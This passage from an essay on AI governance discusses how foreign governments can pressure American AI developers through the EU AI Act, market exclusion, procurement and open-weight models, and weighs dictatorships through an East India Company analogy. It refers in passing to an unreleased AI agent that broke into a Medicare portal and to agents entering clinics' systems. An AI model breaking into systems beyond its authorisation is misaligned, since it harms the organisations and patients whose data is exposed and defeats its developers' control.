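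Governments also weaken their position by competing for these projects. Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, writes in *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI* that summits meant for cooperation on AI have become places to announce investments. The pressure Lindblom described on politicians who want investment also works between countries.

### Can foreign governments make developers listen?

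The European Union has the strongest legal powers of any foreign authority over American developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, wherever their developers are based. The rules require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at nearly $17 billion a quarter for a year, 3% would be about $2 billion, compared with the $1 million per violation that California can seek under SB 53.

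But the Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was unreleased, so if it had broken into France's health ministry, the Act might not have applied, leaving France to rely on its ordinary hacking law.

A single country can sometimes get an AI company to change its product by closing its market. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with clearer information about how it used data, a way for people to object to that use, and an age check. Italy is a large, rich country, and other European countries might have copied its rules. If Kenya tried the same thing, OpenAI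 might decide that the Kenyan market wasn't worth the trouble, and Kenyan students would lose the service. Several African countries with common rules would have a better chance of getting changes.

Governments can also set conditions as customers. Ramos points out that public purchasing is roughly 13% of GDP in the rich countries of the OECD, and that contracts can require safety tests and a way to challenge harmful decisions. This works for a small country too, provided it has competing suppliers and officials who can check the tests. Technical skill alone isn't enough, because even Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best in the world, depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that MPs want a separate regulator with the power to demand independent checks and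 halt dangerous tests.

A country that can't influence American developers may be able to rely on them less. Ramos advises most governments to adapt small open models to local languages instead of trying to build their own from scratch. A ministry that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever Anthropic or the Commerce Department decides, and a model some months behind the best is good enough for many public services. The ministry still needs chips to run it, and if the model is Chinese, its developer had to train it under China's censorship rules. Engineers can retrain the model to fill in what it leaves out, but they first have to notice the gaps.

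This would help the student and the hospital in Nairobi, but not a patient whose records an American agent exposes.

### When the local ruler is worse

Some governments don't deserve more influence over AI companies. People in a dictatorship may trust a foreign company more than their own rulers, and they may be right to do so. A woman whose government bans books on contraception can ask a foreign model about contraception. If her government had the powers over developers that Australia wants, it could use those powers to find out what she had asked.

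Foreign companies don't always protect the activists and journalists who use their services. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information that helped them identify the journalist Shi Tao, who was then sentenced to ten years in prison. Google, by contrast, stopped censoring its search results in mainland China in 2010, after hackers targeted the email accounts of human rights activists. Companies' country restrictions can also exclude the people with the most to gain. Iranians can't officially use ChatGPT, partly because of American sanctions, so an open-weight model on a private computer may help them more.

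The East India Company's defenders also said it governed better than the local alternatives. John Stuart Mill, who worked for the Company for 35 years, wrote much of its case to Parliament in 1858. Warren Hastings, the Company's former governor-general, had claimed in his defence that rulers in Asia had always held arbitrary power. Burke, who led his prosecution, mocked this as "geographical morality", the idea that a man's duties change with his latitude. The Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795, but Burke's objection is still a good one, because a bad local ruler doesn't entitle a foreign company to treat people carelessly.

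The two cases also differ in consent, since the woman asking about contraception chose the foreign model, while the farmers of Bengal never chose the Company. Her choice is a good reason for a developer to resist a government that wants to censor or identify her, but it doesn't excuse the developer from its duties to strangers.

Even in a dictatorship, a developer whose agent gets into a clinic's computer systems can warn the clinic directly, without handing the patients' files to the interior ministry. The choice is harder when a partly democratic government issues orders that mix safety and censorship. The developer then has to judge which orders it should obey, though nobody in the country elected it to do that. It should at least publish the orders it receives and its reasons for refusing any it refuses, so that local courts and newspapers can argue about both.

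Burke looked for a remedy in Britain, which had chartered the East India Company, and the same approach could help people whose governments are too weak or too repressive to act for them. Congress or California could require developers to notify any organisation their AI agents break into, anywhere in the world, within a few days, and let foreign victims sue in American courts. A Kenyan clinic that was broken into could then sue even if Kenya had no leverage over the developer, but that right would depend on legislators whom Kenyans cannot vote out.
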